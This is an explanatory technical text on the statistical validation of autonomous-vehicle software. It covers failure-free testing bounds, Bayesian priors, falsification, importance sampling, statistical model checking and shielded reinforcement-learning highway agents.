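Suppose each test run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, a tester can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every p that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

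(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand runs without a failure put the probability of failure below about 0.3 per cent per run. One failure among the thousand raises that bound to about 0.47 per cent.

The formula is easy to misuse because n counts independent trials. A car that makes one decision per second makes 60 in a minute, but each decision depends on the situation the last one created, so a one-minute run is closer to one trial than to 60. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision of a run-time monitor as a trial and acknowledge that independence is then approximate at best. They also show that if the log records failures without separating false alarms from missed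 dangers, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Some failures don't appear in the log directly. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to judge whether the intervention was right.

### The billion-hour target

For some critical aircraft equipment, the target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years.

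In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did the classic calculation at NASA for an even stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They found that a test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A sound estimate needs more than one failure, so a real test would take longer still.

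They also considered whether engineers could repeatedly test and repair a program, then extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over five repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less suitable for a learned controller, because retraining can also break behaviour that was previously correct.

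Faster testing looks more promising today than it did then. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 machines covers three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has relaxed the old limit. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each run as passed or failed is correct. For example, a billion simulated hours provide little evidence about the real system if the simulator models the brakes incorrectly.

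In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the same two researchers examined testing, redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even together these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications demanded. Society could then accept the system with openly limited confidence, set a weaker target, or do without it. The limit on what can be validated depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. The researchers deny having set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though readers often credit them with one.

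Their point is about what people can know before a system enters service, and it doesn't imply that the system is dangerous. Scheduled air transport is very safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledged in a workshop talk, although nobody showed in advance that its software would meet the billion-hour figure.

### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/n bound does not use anything the tester knew beforehand. Bayesian methods do, and this can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches for automated cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that an automated car does no worse, a tester without prior evidence needs 275 million miles without a death.

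Now suppose that engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. They needn't say how the other 10 per cent is spread over worse possibilities. Zhao and colleagues calculate with the least favourable spread, which here puts all of it on a car only just worse than the target, since that car is the hardest to expose by driving. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies them by about 1 + p, where p is the target rate, so

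9·e^(p·n) = 19, which gives n ≈ 0.75/p

That is about 69 million miles, a quarter of the original figure. By the same reasoning, a tester with only 10 per cent confidence at the start needs 476 million miles, more than a tester without prior evidence.

For the aviation target, 0.75/p comes to about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years. Strong prior evidence shortens the test by three quarters, but it is still impossibly long. Anyone who is already 95 per cent confident that the system meets the target needs no test, but then the whole claim rests on whatever justified that confidence. Testing also can't support a rate lower than the one the engineers believed in beforehand, and deaths during the test greatly increase the mileage required. With 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 79 billion miles to support a rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, while the classical calculation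 needs 5 billion.

For a sealed network, the hard part is justifying the initial confidence. The supplier's process records might help. Zhao and colleagues favour simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by ordinary means. A carmaker that adds its own run-time check to the sealed unit therefore makes the car safer and gives the statistical analysis a better starting point.

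### Steering the tests towards failure

Random traffic is mostly uneventful, so most random tests find nothing wrong. Falsification instead searches for a run that violates a requirement. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, which combines conditions on measured values with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each run then gets a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The score's absolute value measures the margin.

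For the requirement "the gap is always at least 10 m", the score is the smallest value of the gap minus 10 during the run. If the car ahead brakes gently and the gap never falls below 40 m, the score is 30. If it brakes harder and the smallest gap is 14 m, the score is 4. Both runs pass, but the lower score means the second came closer to a violation, so an optimiser tries even harder braking. The gap then shrinks to 8 m, and the search stops because the score of −2 indicates a violation. For a requirement that uses "eventually", the score is the largest value during the run instead of the smallest, and for two requirements joined by "and", it is the lower of their scores.

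Falsification does not require access to the controller's weights. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a standard benchmark as its running example, in which a vehicle with an automatic transmission starts from rest and the search varies only the throttle and brake signals. Some variants do use the controller's internal state. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifAI, which alternates between lowering the score and trying inputs that raise a coverage measure. For networks, such measures usually count activated neurons, so they can't be computed for a sealed unit.

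How the score is calculated affects how well the search works. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) compared two versions of the score in 100 searches for each combination of system and formula. A search counted as settled once its lowest score had stayed the same for 300 iterations. Searches seemed to settle better with one version, though it was not designed for this.

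A search that converges to a positive score may have reached only a local minimum, where every small change makes the run safer but a very different run would crash. Falsification can therefore find failures but doesn't bound their probability. A tester who runs 1,000 such simulations without a violation can't apply the 3/n bound, because the optimiser chose the runs instead of sampling them at random from traffic.

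### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling also steers the tests, but the tester records how much this distorts the traffic and can then correct for it. Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one run in 10,000, and the car driven by the network crashes in half of those runs. The true crash probability is 0.00005, and 1,000 ordinary runs will probably contain no crash.

The tester instead makes the car ahead stop hard in half of all runs, and about 250 of 1,000 runs end in a crash. Emergency stops are 5,000 times as common in these runs as in real traffic, so the tester gives each crash a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated crash probability per run is then 250/5,000/1,000 = 0.00005, which is the correct value.

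The method becomes unreliable when the altered traffic underrepresents another kind of failure. Suppose the network also crashes when a car cuts in sharply, which happens in one run in 1,000, and the altered traffic makes this a thousand times rarer. Most tests of 1,000 runs will then contain no such crash and give an estimated crash probability about 20 times too low. If one occurs, it counts as 1,000 crashes and raises the estimate to 100 per cent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It is worst for a black box because the tester has to guess where the failures are before sampling them.

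Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one run in ten brings the cars within 10 m of each other, one in ten of those within 5 m, one in ten of those within 2 m, and one in ten of those to a crash, the crash probability is one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the tester sees about 100 successes at each, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no crash. *From Research to Practice*, a 2026 review of driving-system testing in industry, recommends the technique for black-box driving systems, with scenarios drawn from a distribution learned from real traffic. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar methods and that scenarios with many variables are the main obstacle. The stages also have to lead towards the failure, so the method can't guide the tester to an unusual situation in which the network suddenly accelerates if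 similar situations produce no near misses.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied these methods to a commercial autonomous truck's planner, adding errors to the positions it perceived. Two learned sampling methods found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none, and a statistical summary of the errors then showed which patterns of sensor noise caused them. This result concerns finding and diagnosing failures, but importance sampling can also bound their probability, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does for sets of starting states. Such a bound holds only if the weights are right and the sampling reaches every important kind of failure.

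### Statistical model checking

An ordinary model checker explores every reachable state. A statistical one runs many random simulations, checks each against a temporal-logic formula, and estimates the probability that the formula holds. The number of runs depends on the precision required and not on the size of the system. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

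n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 runs, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million. The method bounds probabilities, and an engineer can study any violations that occur during the runs. It works well for telling a 5 per cent crash rate from a 1 per cent one, but poorly for very rare events unless the tester combines it with importance sampling.

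A variation builds a simpler model from the observed behaviour. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a surrogate for a driving system in one specified traffic scenario and proves safety properties of it, which carry over to the real system with a stated probability. The guarantee applies only to that scenario, but it allows for mismatch between the surrogate and the system, unlike a proof about an extracted tree or automaton that is merely assumed to match.

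### Highway agents in ProB and SimB

The group that set the ABZ case also produced the most detailed statistical study of highway agents. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) reports Vu's work with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel, which links trained agents to a formal B model. SimB, a simulator built on the animator ProB, translates each step of the agent into an event of the model. The model describes only the agent's externally visible behaviour, and its guards can act as a shield.

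Vu ran every agent 1,000 times on a three-lane road. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds, with one decision per second. An early shield used fixed distances, such as requiring 40 m of free road before the car could accelerate. Leuschel later wrote a shield based on the RSS formula. The table gives the share of runs without a crash.

| Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first version | 45.4% | 91.8% | |
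| Higher crash penalty, first version | 78.5% | 97.4% | |
| Base, retrained | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher crash penalty, retrained | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The team replayed the crashes of the first shielded version with the higher penalty to find out what to change, which the percentages alone could not show. In almost all of them, the agent was choosing "slower", but its lowest target speed was 20 m/s and the car ahead was driving more slowly. Lowering the minimum to 19 m/s seemed to help for a bad reason, since the ego car sometimes fell behind all the other traffic and drove alone. For the retrained agents, Vu allowed speeds down to zero and raised the reward for driving fast. The base agent's crash rate without a shield fell from 54.6 to 7 per cent.

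The team also used replay to check each new shield. They tested whether the shield would block one of the actions that led to a recorded crash, then ran new random simulations to see whether the crash rate had fallen. The simulations matter more because a blocked replay rules out only that exact sequence of events.

Counting only crashes can leave near misses undetected. The first base agent avoided crashes in 91.8 per cent of its shielded runs, but it kept the required distances of 10 m lengthwise and 2 m sideways in only 49.2 per cent. In a longer test, some of those near misses would probably have become crashes.

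The RSS shield allowed no crashes in 1,000 one-minute runs with each of the two retrained agents. A thousand such runs are less than 17 hours of driving. By the 3/n bound, they are compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a crash rate as high as one every five and a half hours. Vu acknowledges that the runs also can't show that the RSS shield is better than the older one, which allowed one crash in 1,000 runs with each agent.

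The adversarial agent was more informative. Because its rewards favoured crashes, it in effect searched for failures as a falsifier does, though it had trained without a shield. It crashed in 13 of 1,000 runs under the RSS shield, mostly at top speed, when the car's braking distance was longer than the distance at which it could perceive other cars. The ordinary agents had the same shield, road and simulator, but they hadn't driven the car into the situations that the shield couldn't handle.

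### Stark and changes in conditions

In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) analysed the ABZ highway with Stark, a tool for systems that operate under uncertainty. They modelled one car as an agent and the rest of the traffic as its environment. They then wrote questions in the temporal logic RobTL about how well the agent's safety withstands disturbances, and used statistical model checking to answer them. They also discuss how a related logic, DisTL, could validate the trained agents.

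This addresses a weakness in Vu's percentages, which describe one set of conditions. An engineer could measure how much more often the car crashes if every position reading is a metre off, or if other drivers react half a second later. If a small disturbance causes a large rise in crashes, a good score under normal conditions is a poor guide to safety on the road. The result again covers only the disturbances that somebody thought to include.

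### One distribution, one simulator, one version

Suppose that in the simulator the car ahead makes an emergency stop in one run in 10,000, and the network always crashes when it does. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no emergency stop. If it contains none, the tester reports a crash probability below 0.3 per cent, which is true for the simulated traffic. On a road where such stops happen in one run in 50, the same network crashes 2 per cent of the time, almost seven times the reported bound. Something similar explains why the network with no crashes in 1,000 runs had thousands of counterexamples under verification.

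More simulated runs can't correct a faulty simulator, because they all use the same simulated traffic. If an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator omits something that would push the crash rate above the target, their confidence that the car meets the target can't exceed 95 per cent, however long the simulation runs. Only comparing the simulator with real cars can reduce that doubt.

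Retraining violates the other condition, that p stays the same throughout the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. It would take 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, almost three years to cover 275 million miles. A supplier that releases a new network every few months would never complete that test on any version. If the unit is sealed, the carmaker also can't see how much each update changed.

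Evidence about an old version can keep some value if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much, for a case where the first version drove 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If confidence in the comparison between the two versions is only 80 per cent, the new version needs more test driving than the old one did, because the old version had strong evidence from before the road tests and the new one has only that comparison. Even 80 per cent may be too high for a retrained network.

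Evidence also loses most of its value after a milder kind of change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city with its software unchanged. In the paper's example, which assumes 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper also counts retraining as a change of context, but leaves its effect to future work.

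Zhao and colleagues suggest that miles driven with earlier networks might still count, because a separate safety subsystem could keep the whole car's failure rate roughly constant from one network to the next. They add that a new network changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. Vu's adversarial agent is an extreme example, since the RSS shield had a perfect record with two other agents but not with this one.
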